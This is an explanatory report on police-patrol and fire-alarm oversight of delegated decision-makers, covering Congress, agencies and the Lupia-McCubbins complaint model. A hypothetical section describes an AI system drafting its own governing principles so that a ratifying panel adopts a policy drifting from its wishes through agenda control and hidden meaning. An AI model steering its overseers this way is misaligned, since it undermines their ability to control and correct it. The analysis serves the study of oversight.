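# Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight: can complaints keep a delegated decision-maker in check?

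## Why delegates need watching, and two ways to do it

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways to check on someone who makes decisions on another's behalf. Under police-patrol oversight, whoever delegated the decisions inspects some of them. Under fire-alarm oversight, they wait until somebody complains. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz coined the terms in a 1984 article on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire-alarm oversight. Other scholars have since applied the idea to courts and elections.

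The *overseer* is the person or body that hands over a decision and may reverse it, and the *delegate* is whoever then makes the decision. Political scientists and economists mostly write "principal" and "agent", but this report uses "delegate" because "agent" now also means an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.

### Delegation and drift

McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that people delegate to those with the training when they visit a doctor or send their children to school. The doctor may in turn hand part of the job to a specialist. Congress does much the same when it passes a law with a broad aim and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules.

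Members of Congress lack the agency's technical knowledge and have other work to do. An essay from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, cites a 1993 survey in which 72 percent of members spent little or almost no time on oversight. Nearly half did not include it among the five activities, from a list of twelve, that they wanted to spend more time on. The survey is old, but oversight has hardly become easier since. The Congressional Research Service suggests in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) that the size of the modern executive branch may make oversight more demanding now than it was in the 1880s.

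In 2004 Congress passed a food allergen law that told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to define "gluten-free" for food labels, and left the agency to decide what the definition should be. Gluten is a group of proteins in wheat, rye and barley. In people with celiac disease, it triggers antibodies that damage the lining of the small intestine, and Food Safety Magazine lists osteoporosis, infertility and intestinal cancers among the resulting risks. The FDA's *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Foods* (2013) allows the claim only on foods that contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. Labels had to comply from August 2014, about ten years after Congress gave the instruction, as the law firm OFW Law noted in *"Gluten-Free" Now Has an Official FDA Definition*.

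The FDA said its purpose was to make sure that people with celiac disease receive truthful and accurate information about foods with the label. But Carvajal (2013), in a post on a food-and-drug law blog titled *Whew! "Gluten-Free" Claim Threshold Remains 20 ppm*, pointed out that the agency's own safety assessment had put the level of concern for these people below 20 parts per million. If Congress meant "gluten-free" to mean "safe for anyone with celiac disease", the limit looks too high. There could be good reasons for it. Perhaps factories could not reliably measure anything lower, or a stricter limit would have left so few foods with the label that people with the disease ended up eating worse. Or perhaps the agency gave too much weight to what suited manufacturers. A legislator can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

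*Drift* is the gap between what the overseer wanted and what the delegate does. *Hidden information* is whatever the delegate knows about the consequences of a decision that the overseer does not. With the gluten rule, nobody kept anything secret, and a lawyer could read the safety assessment and blog about it. But a busy legislator lacks the ability to judge whether the assessment should have settled the matter. McCubbins makes this point in general terms, arguing that legislators have plenty of sources of information outside the agency but struggle to work out which to trust. Some drift takes no expertise to spot, such as the years the gluten rule was taking.

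Drift doesn't require bad faith either, though a difference of aims makes it more likely. According to McCubbins, the overseer loses out only if three conditions hold together: the delegate can act without asking first, the two want at least partly different things, and the overseer lacks an effective check afterwards, because it either cannot reverse the decision or cannot evaluate it.

The check can be weaker than it looks. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast-track procedure for overturning agency rules. Suppose a legislator in 2013 wanted a limit of 5 parts per million. Overturning the FDA's rule would have restored the *status quo*, the policy that stays in force when the overseer turns a proposal down. That was no binding federal definition, rather than the stricter limit the legislator wanted. So a legislator who thought the rule much too lax still had good reason to leave it alone.

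Some scholars have concluded that delegating to experts amounts to giving up the decision. The sociologist Max Weber thought that officials guard their knowledge to keep the upper hand. Others reply that a legislature has plenty of control through budgets, appointments and careers. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, think both camps assume an answer to the main question of whether the overseer can find out enough. An overseer with every power to reward, punish and reverse may still have abdicated in practice if it cannot tell which of its delegate's actions deserve which response.

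### Two ways to find out

Lupia and McCubbins identify three ways an overseer can get information. It can look for itself. It can ask the delegate, who probably knows the answer but may not want to share it. Or it can listen to an informed outsider, which saves it the trouble of looking, though the outsider may have reasons to mislead it. Police patrols rely on the first method, and fire alarms rely mainly on the third.

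In *police-patrol oversight* the overseer inspects a sample of the delegate's decisions on its own initiative, hoping to find and fix departures from what it wanted and to discourage new ones. This lets it see decisions that nobody has objected to, but it takes staff, money and attention. The more decisions the overseer inspects, the less it saves by delegating, and if it re-examined every decision it would save nothing. The Congressional Research Service's example is the yearly round of budget hearings, in which members of the appropriations subcommittees question the heads of agencies about how their agencies are doing.

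In *fire-alarm oversight*, the overseer sets up ways for other people to examine the delegate's decisions, object to them and ask for a remedy, and acts when they do. A person or group that objects is called the *complainant*. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, argue that the critical feature of an alarm is that it gives the boss reliable notice of bad performance with little or no effort or expense on the boss's part. The complainant bears most of the burden instead, by watching the delegate, gathering evidence and protesting, though the overseer still has to keep the channel open and respond. The overseer examines only the decisions that somebody noticed and objected to.

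The ordinary American procedure for making rules lets people raise alarms before a rule takes effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must announce that it is considering an issue, invite comments from anyone interested and address the evidence they submit. The FDA proposed the figure of 20 parts per million before adopting it, so people who thought it too high could object before it bound any bakery. Complaints can therefore come before a rule does harm, provided that someone foresees the harm.

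Real cases mix the two methods. The Congressional Research Service classes the 2014 scandal over veterans' health care as an example of fire-alarm oversight. CNN and others reported long waits for treatment and deaths among veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and passed a law. But one of those who reported the problem was the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general, whose job is to inspect the department. Police-patrol oversight inside a department can therefore serve as a fire alarm for the legislature.

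### From harm to correction

After a harm occurs, an alarm works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the decision that caused it, and complains. The overseer must then believe the complaint and act on it. The rest of this reference goes through these steps in order and examines where they fail.

Each step can be harder than it looks. Imagine a woman with celiac disease who eats bread labeled gluten-free every day. The bread contains 15 parts of gluten per million, which is legal, but suppose it is enough to hurt her. She may feel nothing until her bones thin years later. If she does feel ill, she has to suspect the bread rather than last week's restaurant meal, and then the FDA's threshold rather than a baker who broke the rule, which would call for a different remedy. Then she has to decide that writing to the agency or her member of Congress is worth her time. Whoever reads the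 letter has to judge whether she is right, which is hard without *verification*, an independent check of whether a complaint is true. If the agency won't change its rule, a law forcing it to do so needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or enough votes to override a veto. McCubbins observes that an agency can survive by pleasing just one of the three.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe the early steps of a complaint. A person first perceives an injury (naming). It becomes a grievance when they hold somebody responsible (blaming), and a dispute when they ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Felstiner, Abel and Sarat stress that any of these steps may fail to happen, and that each is subjective and unstable. In fire-alarm oversight, people complain to an overseer instead of the party they hold responsible, so they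 must also be believed and get the overseer to act.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the five steps after a harm succeeds four times in five, given that the step before it succeeded. Then only about a third of harms lead to a correction (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). A complaint is much more likely when there are many victims. If 500 people suffer the same harm, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of noticing it, tracing it and complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is above 99 percent. Alarms work best in such cases, because one victim can speak for everybody. But this calculation assumes that the victims' chances are independent. If they all miss the harm for the same reason, say because it takes ten years to show, the overseer hears no more from 500 victims than from one.

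### When an AI drafts and people ratify

The delegate can also be an AI system. Suppose a company runs an AI system that answers the public's medical questions. The company has the system draft the principles that will govern its own answers, and a panel of twelve people reads the draft and votes to adopt or reject it. The draft is a case of *AI-drafted values*, meaning principles for an AI's conduct that an AI system wrote or helped to write. The panel's decision is called *ratification*. One principle in the draft is to put reassurance ahead of detail when a user seems frightened. The panel thinks this is humane and adopts the draft.

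Nothing takes effect until the panel agrees, an advantage Congress did not have with the FDA, but the panel has given up the choice of what to vote on. Lupia and McCubbins picture policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. Here, 0 stands for full detail for every user and 1 for reassurance and nothing else. Suppose the panel would want 0.2 if it understood everything, and the text already in force sits at 0.7. A draft at 0.5 wins the vote because it is 0.3 from what the panel wants, while the old text is 0.5 away. The result is a drift of 0.3 even though the vote was honest and well informed, and any other draft short of 0.7 would have passed too.

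Hidden information makes this worse. The panel may think the sentence about frightened users means 0.5, when in practice it means 0.9 because many people with medical questions seem frightened. In that case, the panel has voted for something further from what it wants than the text it rejected. A panel able to rewrite the sentence could do better only if it knew which way to change it.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory of delegation to AI in public administration. They note that a system without intentions can still depart from its overseer's goals because of biased training data or badly defined objectives. They expect that overseers will struggle to see how the system reached a decision, that people will lack a clear way to challenge it, and that the overseer will gradually lose the staff and skill needed to take the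 job back. These difficulties would weaken the chain from harm to correction at the steps of tracing, complaining and acting, respectively. Their own data come from a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, in which descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government and lowered their sense of control. Because the experiment measured attitudes, it doesn't show how often the three difficulties arise in practice.

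Complaints might still get the panel's mistake corrected, but they work badly for the kinds of harm in this example. Some frightened users will put off seeing a doctor and learn of a tumour a year later, which is a *late harm*, and hardly any of them will trace it to one sentence in a set of principles. Many more will lose only a useful fact or two, a *diffuse harm* too small for any one of them to bother complaining about. A toddler whose parent typed the question cannot complain, so a *proxy complainant*, an office or person with the power to complain for those who cannot, would have to do it.

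## The 1984 case for relying on complaints, and how Congress behaves

Political scientists first used the idea of fire-alarm oversight to defend Congress. Before 1984, many scholars thought that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies, because it held few formal investigations and rarely checked on agencies systematically. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) name John Bibby, Theodore Lowi and Morris Ogul among the scholars who thought committees were unwilling to supervise agencies.

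The critics disagreed about why Congress neglected oversight, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1984 article. Lowi thought modern policy is so complex that Congress has to hand authority to agencies and then can't supervise them. Others thought members kept their distance on purpose, to keep politics out of the agencies. Still others thought Congress spread its power too widely for any oversight body to be strong enough to do the job.

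The accusation that Congress neglects oversight persisted after the 1984 article. Kriner (2009) counts Congress's frequent failure to conduct vigorous, sustained oversight among the three main reasons Americans think so badly of it. Postell (2023) describes an "abdication hypothesis", on which members care more about re-election than about controlling policy, and so don't much mind what agencies decide. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), Morris Fiorina similarly argued in the 1980s that oversight takes time and effort and brings members little political reward.

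McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, agreed that members of Congress want re-election, but thought this gives them good reason to oversee agencies, provided that other people watch for problems.

### Why a politician would wait for complaints

In the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik breaks the argument into three assumptions. First, Congress has two ways to check on agencies, and police patrols take more work because Congress has to read the documents, commission the studies, visit the sites and hold the hearings. Second, members seek re-election, so they look for chances to claim credit and avoid blame. Third, agencies act as agents of Congress, so Congress is in a position to control them.

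A made-up example shows why these assumptions favour alarms. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, and 20 of them go against what Congress wanted. Five of the 20 hurt groups that notice, know whom to blame and will thank a member of Congress for helping. Nobody notices the other 15. A committee has enough staff to inspect 50 decisions picked at random. On average, it will find one bad decision, which is three times as likely to be one that nobody noticed as one that a group cares about. If the committee instead skips the inspections and three of the five injured groups complain, it can fix three bad decisions and earn the thanks of three groups, without using staff time to search.

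McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators prefer alarms, roughly because inspectors spend most of their time on decisions consistent with legislators' goals and, by checking only a small sample, miss most of the decisions that aren't. When a member waits for complaints, interest groups and citizens do the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz also concluded that Congress won't neglect oversight, since alarms take members almost no effort and bring them credit. If they were right, counting investigations was the wrong way for scholars to measure oversight.

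According to Wikisum, McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms more effective as well as cheaper, partly because laws are often vague. Congress often states its goals so loosely that an inspector couldn't tell whether an agency had violated them. The Clean Water Act, for instance, protects "the Nation's waters" without settling which waters count, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later wrote a rule that went well beyond the waters boats can use. An inspector would have had trouble checking the agency's decision about a wetland against the statute. But a landowner who complains that he can't drain his wetland gives members of Congress a definite question to answer.

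It's a fair point, but the members may be making a new decision instead of clarifying the old one. The members who passed the Act may have disagreed about wetlands or never thought about them, and many will have left Congress by the time the landowner writes. Today's members learn from his complaint that somebody dislikes the rule, and then decide what they would like the law to mean.

The easiest of the three assumptions to doubt is that Congress can control agencies. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, notes on a critique by the political scientist Terry Moe, theorists of congressional control assume that it exists and then illustrate how it might work. This shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Rachel Potter, whose book Magazinnik teaches alongside the 1984 article, adds that agencies move first and can use procedures to their own advantage. Magazinnik's example is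 the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, which runs to more than 2,400 pages but doesn't settle whether insured women must pay for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services settled that in a rule, so anyone who objected was arguing against a policy it had already chosen.

### Alarms built into procedure

An accurate complaint can still come too late for Congress to reverse an agency's decision. For example, if policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, the House might want 0.3, the Senate 0.5 and the president 0.7. They pass a vague law on the understanding that the agency will choose 0.5, but it chooses 0.65. People complain, and both the House and the Senate would rather go back to 0.5, but the president prefers 0.65 and vetoes their bill. Unless Congress can override the veto, the agency's choice stands.

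McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, began, as the 1984 article did, with the limited resources that elected officials have for monitoring. They looked for a remedy in administrative procedures, the steps an agency must complete before it decides. They distinguished these from oversight, in which politicians monitor, reward and punish an agency. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, they hypothesized that politicians wrote much of administrative law to help themselves keep control of policy. Wikisum also records that they extended the argument to the structure of agencies in 1989, using the EPA as their case.

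On this view, the ordinary rules of American administration contain several alarms. The notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act let people object to the FDA's gluten limit while it was still a proposal. People with *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, can ask a judge to strike down the final rule, and the court then does the work of examining it. The process also takes time, and a final rule normally can't take effect until thirty days after the agency publishes it.

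Delay gives opponents time to study a proposal and call their member of Congress, and it gives politicians time to bargain with the agency. It doesn't remove the president's veto in the example above, but it lets members threaten the agency's budget or embarrass its head before anyone has spent money on complying. Early pressure matters because bakeries that have changed their recipes to meet a gluten limit, for example, have a reason to defend that limit against any other.

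Congress can also choose which groups find it easier to complain. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that it can make an agency more accessible to the groups it wants to help. It could, for example, pay their expenses or make the agency consult a committee on which they have seats. Political scientists call this *deck-stacking*. The idea is that these groups will give the agency evidence while it is deciding, and will alert Congress if it ignores them.

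An agency that expects complaints to make Congress step in may never drift from what Congress wants. Fire-alarm oversight can therefore work without any complaints, which makes the theory hard to test. If Congress rarely steps in, agencies may be behaving because they fear complaints, but it is also possible that nobody is watching or that members ignore the complaints they receive. To tell these apart, a researcher needs evidence of what the agencies did, not just how often Congress stepped in.

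Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* ("McNollgast" is a joint nickname for McCubbins, Noll and Weingast), doubts that Congress designed the ordinary procedures for this purpose. He knows of no sign of such a purpose in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act. He also thinks the procedures are a clumsy way to protect the original bargain. They give a law's opponents the same chance to take part as its supporters, and they tend to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes the rule, which may well be groups that lost in Congress. When somebody raises an alarm, the members of Congress who respond are those in office at the time, who may have no attachment to the bargain their predecessors struck.

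Asimow accepts that Congress sometimes stacks the deck by adding extra procedures to particular laws. His objection is strongest against the claim about ordinary notice and comment, and Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* supports him there. It examines how the agency in charge of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, handled comments when it overhauled the way Medicare pays doctors. If Congress had stacked the deck, the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors whom the new system was meant to benefit. Balla found that it was more responsive to the doctors who expected their fees to fall.

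This result comes from one reform at one agency, and Balla cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. It is hard to reconcile with deck-stacking, but it fits a simpler account of complaints quite well, in which people who are about to lose money have a strong reason to write and the agency listens to them.

### Do legislators prefer alarms?

People who cite the 1984 article often fail to separate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that legislators prefer alarms, that alarms take less of legislators' time and effort, and that alarms serve the public better.

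Textbooks and think tanks tend to treat Congress's preference for alarms as settled. Brookings, for instance, describes Congress as favouring alarms and avoiding patrols, but its source is the 1984 article. That article is mainly an argument about what members would do if they wanted re-election, so showing what they actually do requires other evidence.

The best-known count of congressional oversight is in Joel Aberbach's book *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990). Using committee calendars for the first half of a series of odd-numbered years, Aberbach found that oversight took up about 8 percent of committees' hearing and meeting days in 1961 and about 25 percent in 1983. This is evidence against the view that Congress neglects oversight. The implications for McCubbins and Schwartz's argument are less clear. They class hearings as a police-patrol tool, which would mean that patrolling increased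 in the years before their 1984 paper argued that Congress prefers fire alarms. But a committee can also call a hearing because of a complaint, so some of the increase may have been fire-alarm oversight.

Steven Balla and Christopher Deering tried to deal with this in 2013 by sorting hearings into patrols and alarms, and they found more patrols. MacDonald and McGrath cite their article alongside Aberbach's work as evidence that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring. The result is evidence against the idea that Congress simply prefers alarms, but there is good reason to think hearings aren't a fair sample of oversight, which would weaken that evidence.

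Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, argue that scholars have relied too heavily on hearings because hearings are public and easy to count. A hearing follows months or years of work, and most committee work never leads to one. One committee staffer told them that everyone wants a hearing without understanding how much work it takes, then offered, "tell us something to look into and we'll do it." Investigating a problem that someone else reports is nearly pure fire-alarm oversight, but it would not appear in a count of hearings. Neither would *casework*, in which a member's office takes up an individual voter's problem with an agency.

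So a count of hearings probably misses many complaints, but it also misses a lot of patrolling. Selin and Moore reproduce the Congressional Research Service's list of common oversight techniques, which includes reading the official journal where agencies publish their rules, requiring reports from agencies by law, and attaching conditions to agency budgets. None of these depends on a complaint. The legal scholar Jack Beermann argued in 2006 that Congress is deeply involved in the everyday administration of the law. Much of what a theory built around complaints leaves out is routine work of this kind.

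To study less visible oversight, Selin and Moore examined the main oversight committee in each chamber from 1999 to 2021. They compared hearings with committee staff reports and with evaluations by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. According to Knowt's *Congressional Oversight*, a set of anonymous class notes, there were 3,061 hearings, 744 committee reports and 6,248 GAO documents, and about 58 percent of the reports had no associated hearing. If the notes are accurate, these committees received about two GAO documents for every hearing they held.

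These numbers show a good deal of activity, but not how much of it was patrolling. A GAO audit may be routine, or a member may have asked for it after a constituent complained. The committees are also unusual, since oversight is their main job. A committee that mainly writes legislation, such as farm bills, could have quite different numbers.

Selin and Moore's opening case shows how hard it can be to classify even one investigation as a patrol or an alarm. In July 2019 ProPublica reported on a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. The group had been set up in 2016 for roughly 9,500 current and former agents. A House committee opened an investigation soon after the report, which makes it look like a clear case of an alarm. But the committee's staff then relied on reports by the department's inspector general and on information from the GAO,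 both of which inspect agencies routinely. The committee published its findings in a staff report more than two years later and never held a hearing on the group, so a researcher who counted hearings would have missed the investigation.

The balance may also have changed since Aberbach's book. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes a study by Elaine Kamarck, who found that Congress still responds to surprise scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies in advance.

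However, less patrolling doesn't necessarily mean that members of Congress prefer alarms more than they did. A committee that loses half its staff will probably inspect less, whatever its members want. Kamarck herself blames changes in the structure of Congress. Showing a preference would require evidence that members with enough staff for both methods choose to wait for complaints.

The evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that Congress does nothing than it is on which method Congress prefers. Congress uses both methods heavily, and researchers who have tried to count them have not found patrols to be as rare as the theory predicts. McCubbins and Schwartz could still be right about individual members, who can reasonably want to spend their own time on voters' complaints and leave the audits to the GAO.

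### Do alarms cost legislators less?

The claim about cost is easier to accept, at least for the cost of discovering a problem. ProPublica's reporters discovered the Border Patrol group, and Congress paid nothing for their work. But a complaint doesn't reduce the work of proving or fixing a problem, and the committee still had to fight the Trump administration for witnesses and unredacted records.

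Complaints also need sorting. In the made-up example above, three groups wrote in and all three were right. Suppose instead that 200 groups write, three of them are right, and checking a letter takes as long as inspecting a decision. The committee that waits for complaints still finds more bad decisions than the committee that inspects 50 decisions, three against one, but it now does four times as much work. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, assembled 13 million public comments on agency rules and found that members of Congress respond to them selectively. Being selective is one way for members to limit this work, but it means that some complaints go unanswered.

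Alarms shift the burden of oversight onto other people, as McCubbins and Schwartz said, but patrols can do that too. The GAO and the inspectors general have their own staff, so a member can get a lot of inspection done with little of her own time. Taxpayers fund the work, so no single member bears the expense. Alarms therefore save members less than they would if a patrol meant reading the files themselves, as McCubbins and Schwartz picture it.

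A method that is easy for legislators can burden others. Agencies have to answer comments and defend their rules in court, and the people who would benefit from a rule have to wait for it. Asimow worries that anyone who takes the fire-alarm theory seriously will want to add procedures, such as public hearings, cross-examination of the agency's experts and tougher review by judges. These might make drift easier to spot, but they would slow down good rules along with bad ones, so he urges Congress not to add them.

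### Do alarms serve the public better?

Magazinnik sums up the 1984 conclusion as the view that agencies are accountable to Congress "in the most democratic possible way". On this view, voters set the agenda when members act on their complaints. But when McCubbins and Schwartz call alarms effective, they mean that alarms get agencies to follow the goals of Congress. That is good for the public only if the goals are good and the people who complain are a fair sample of the people who get hurt.

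In the made-up example, waiting for complaints fixed three bad decisions, all of them noticed. Inspecting 50 decisions fixes an average of one bad decision, or 0.25 noticed and 0.75 unnoticed. For inspection to do the public more good, an unnoticed bad decision would have to be more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a noticed one ((3 − 0.25) / 0.75). A ratio that high might seem unlikely because people usually notice big harms more easily than small ones, but some harms are large because nobody notices them in time. The sum also leaves out deterrence. An agency that knows any of its 1,000 decisions might be inspected has some reason to be careful with all of them, while one that fears only complaints can be less careful with the 15 that nobody will notice.

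The Border Patrol case is an example of a problem that alarms catch late. The House committee found that the agency had known about the misconduct for years before the story broke, and that it had a pattern of treating the people responsible leniently. The migrants whom the agents mocked couldn't complain about posts in a group they couldn't see. ProPublica's story led to an investigation, but only three years after the group began.

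According to Wikisum, Moe argues that members of Congress who care about re-election will act on alarms only where doing so could help them at the polls, and will let other agencies drift. This criticism uses the 1984 article's own assumption about motives against its conclusion. If members respond to complaints to get credit, they have no reason to respond to people who can't give them any, however loudly those people complain.

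In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein collected more than 14,000 "infractions", meaning things agencies did that could have led to a hearing. Congress was most likely to hold one when the preferences of Congress, the committee and the agency made the threat of new legislation believable. He also found that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do. So Congress can correct an agency, but whether it tries depends partly on politics unrelated to how much harm the agency caused. A committee that learned of the same infractions through its own inspections would face the same politics, so this is a weakness of congressional oversight in general more than of fire alarms in particular.

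Too many successful complaints could also harm the public. Magazinnik's lectures cover a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty of why officials become experts. In the model, government can't match private salaries, so it has to reward expertise with freedom to shape policy, and the officials who want that freedom are the ones with strong views. If Congress reversed an agency whenever a group protested, officials would have less freedom and therefore less reason to learn the subject. Agencies would become more obedient but know less. This is a model's prediction, and it also applies to heavy-handed inspection, but it suggests that less drift isn't always better for the public.

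I think the case that alarms serve the public better is the weakest of the three, largely because of who complains. Bawn observes that complainants are, by definition, people whom the agency's decision affects. This is why they watch the agency, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. A manufacturer that wants a looser safety rule will describe the present one as a disaster, and it may be telling the truth. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) work out when an overseer who can't judge the rule could still learn from such a complaint.

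## When an overseer can learn from a complaint

A legislator can learn from a manufacturer's letter calling a safety rule a disaster only if the manufacturer would have written something different about a good rule. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, which has Lupia and McCubbins's fullest worked example, starts from the observation that lying takes both an opportunity and a motive. Anyone who knows more than his listener has the opportunity, so an overseer who can't check a statement has to work out whether the speaker has a motive.

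### The model

Policies are again points on a line from 0 to 1. Each player has an ideal policy, and the player's payoff from any policy is minus its distance from that ideal. An overseer whose ideal is 0.5 therefore gets −0.3 from a policy at 0.2. The delegate has proposed a new policy, and the overseer can accept it or keep the status quo. Like the panel voting on an AI's draft, she can't amend the proposal. She knows where the status quo lies but not where the proposal lies.

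A complainant knows both. The game then runs as follows:

1. The complainant tells the overseer that the proposal is better for her than the status quo, or that it is worse. He may lie.
2. With some probability, a verifier shows her where the proposal really lies. If this exposes a lie, the complainant pays a penalty.
3. The overseer may pay to inspect the proposal herself, which also shows her exactly where it lies.
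4. She accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

Step 1 is fire-alarm oversight and step 3 is police-patrol oversight. The overseer can use either, both or neither. Only the message "worse" is a complaint in the ordinary sense, but "better" matters at least as much, because she can accept a bad proposal when somebody she trusts vouches for it.

The overseer revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely she would be to hear this message if the proposal were good for her with how likely she would be to hear it if the proposal were bad. She learns less when the two probabilities are closer.

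### Four conditions for learning

Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that can make a complainant's message informative: an expected penalty for lying, costly action, shared preferences and the possibility of verification. To show what each condition lets the overseer rule out, this section keeps her ideal point at 0.5 and the status quo at 0.2, so she prefers any proposal between 0.2 and 0.8 to the status quo.

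The complainant lies only if he gains more from lying than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of verification. If the penalty is 0.2 and the verifier appears half the time, the expected penalty is 0.1. Moving policy by some distance can't benefit anybody by more than that distance, so nobody will lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the status quo, which here is 0.2. If the overseer hears "better", she can rule out proposals between 0.1 and 0.2, and if she hears "worse", she can rule out proposals between 0.2 and 0.3.

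The overseer can't rule out a lie about a proposal at 0.05, because a complainant who wanted policy at 0 would gain 0.15 if it passed. So a modest penalty reliably prevents only lies about small changes, which harm her least.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, illustrate the same idea with dollar amounts. The complainant gets $11 if the overseer keeps the existing policy, $19 if she accepts proposal X and $24 if she accepts proposal Y. X is worse for her than the existing policy, and lying costs him $10. He won't call X better, because he would gain $8 and lose $10. But he would call Y better even if it isn't, because he would gain $13 and lose $10. So if he says the proposal is better, she can rule out X, but she still doesn't know whether to accept Y.

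Outside the model, a liar has to be caught and then punished. Lupia and McCubbins say the penalty need not be large or certain, as long as the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing him once caught and the size of the penalty are all above zero. The overseer can then learn something from a complaint, but it may be very little. If she catches one liar in four and punishes half of those she catches, the actual penalty must be 0.8 to produce an expected penalty of 0.1.

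Costly action differs because the overseer learns from what people do. If making a proposal costs the delegate 0.05, it won't propose a change that could gain it 0.05 or less. When the overseer sees a proposal, she can therefore rule out everything between 0.15 and 0.25, so she knows the change isn't tiny but not its direction. This helps most when she feels very differently about large and small changes.

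Congress has created many such burdens. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, the EPA has to write a rule for testing a chemical before it can write one regulating it. Complainants face burdens too. A person who wants to sue an agency must usually show that the decision damaged their own interests, so a lawsuit is some evidence that the plaintiff has something at stake. But heavy burdens also deter people with good proposals and true complaints. Lupia and McCubbins point out that making action burdensome enough is the same as not delegating.

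*Shared preferences* means only that the complainant and the overseer agree about which of the two options is better, even if they want different policies. A complainant whose ideal is 1 wants something very different from the overseer, but both of them prefer a proposal at 0.4 to the status quo at 0.2. If the overseer is sure that they agree, she can take his word. If she is sure that they disagree, and none of the other conditions holds, she should ignore him. She can't do the opposite of what he recommends, because he would expect this and reverse his message. When she is unsure, the more likely it is that they agree, the more weight she should give to what he says.

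Verification helps in two ways. Sometimes the verifier shows the overseer the truth, and then it doesn't matter what the complainant said. Even when the verifier doesn't appear, the chance of verification makes lying riskier. In the model, the complainant is penalized only if the verifier exposes him, so when there is no chance of verification, the expected penalty is zero however harsh the punishment.

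Apart from extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient for learning. Strengthening any of them never reduces what the overseer can learn. But if all four are missing, she learns nothing from the complainant's message and has to inspect the proposal or rely on what she already believed.

If inspection is also too burdensome, delegation becomes abdication, and the result depends on whether the delegate happens to share the overseer's preferences. Lupia and McCubbins add that she can still protect herself if she can choose a delegate who does.

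### The example, with the payoffs recomputed

In the numerical example, the overseer's ideal is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2, and the delegate's ideal is 0.1. The overseer doesn't know the delegate's ideal, and she thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The delegate would like to propose 0.1, which would move policy away from the overseer's ideal.

*No alarm and no costs.* A proposal about which the overseer knows nothing is, on average, 0.25 from her ideal. The status quo is 0.3 away, so she accepts, expecting −0.25 rather than −0.3. Policy moves to 0.1, and she gets −0.4. Her decision was reasonable given what she knew, but she would have been better off rejecting the proposal.

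With a proposal cost of 0.05, the delegate still makes the proposal, because it gains 0.1 by moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1. The overseer can now rule out proposals between 0.15 and 0.25. The average distance of those that remain is 0.244, still less than 0.3, so she accepts and gets −0.4 again.

A cost of 0.1 would have stopped the delegate from proposing anything and left her with the status quo and −0.3. But it would also have stopped a delegate whose ideal was 0.3, and she would have liked that delegate's proposal.

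Suppose the cost is still 0.05 and there is now a complainant whose ideal, like the delegate's, is 0.1. The overseer mostly trusts him. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he shares her ideal of 0.5 and a 20 percent chance that his ideal is 0.1. He faces no penalty for lying.

She hears "better". An honest friend would say this if the proposal lay between 0.25 and 0.8, and a complainant at 0.1 would say it if the proposal lay between 0 and 0.15. Given her beliefs, the proposal has about a 94 percent chance of being better for her, and accepting it is worth −0.157 on average. So she accepts and gets −0.4 again. The complainant was able to fool her because she had good reason to trust him.

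If the expected penalty for lying is 0.1, it equals the most the complainant could gain from a proposal at 0.1. Lupia and McCubbins assume that a person who gains nothing by lying tells the truth, so he would say "worse". The overseer would then expect −0.348 from accepting, so she would reject. The delegate can foresee this and has no reason to use resources on a proposal that will fail. The status quo stays, and the overseer gets −0.3.

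| Situation | Expected payoff from accepting | Overseer's choice | Her actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no costs | −0.25 | Accepts | −0.4 |
| Proposal cost of 0.05 | −0.244 | Accepts | −0.4 |
| Same cost, and a complainant she mostly trusts says "better" | −0.157 | Accepts | −0.4 |
| Same cost and complainant, with an expected penalty of 0.1 | −0.348 after "worse" | Would reject | −0.3 |

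The article prints −0.238 for the second case and −0.167 for the third, but the correct values are −0.244 and −0.157. The slightly rougher updating rule in the article's appendix would give −0.164 for the third case. None of these differences changes what the overseer does.

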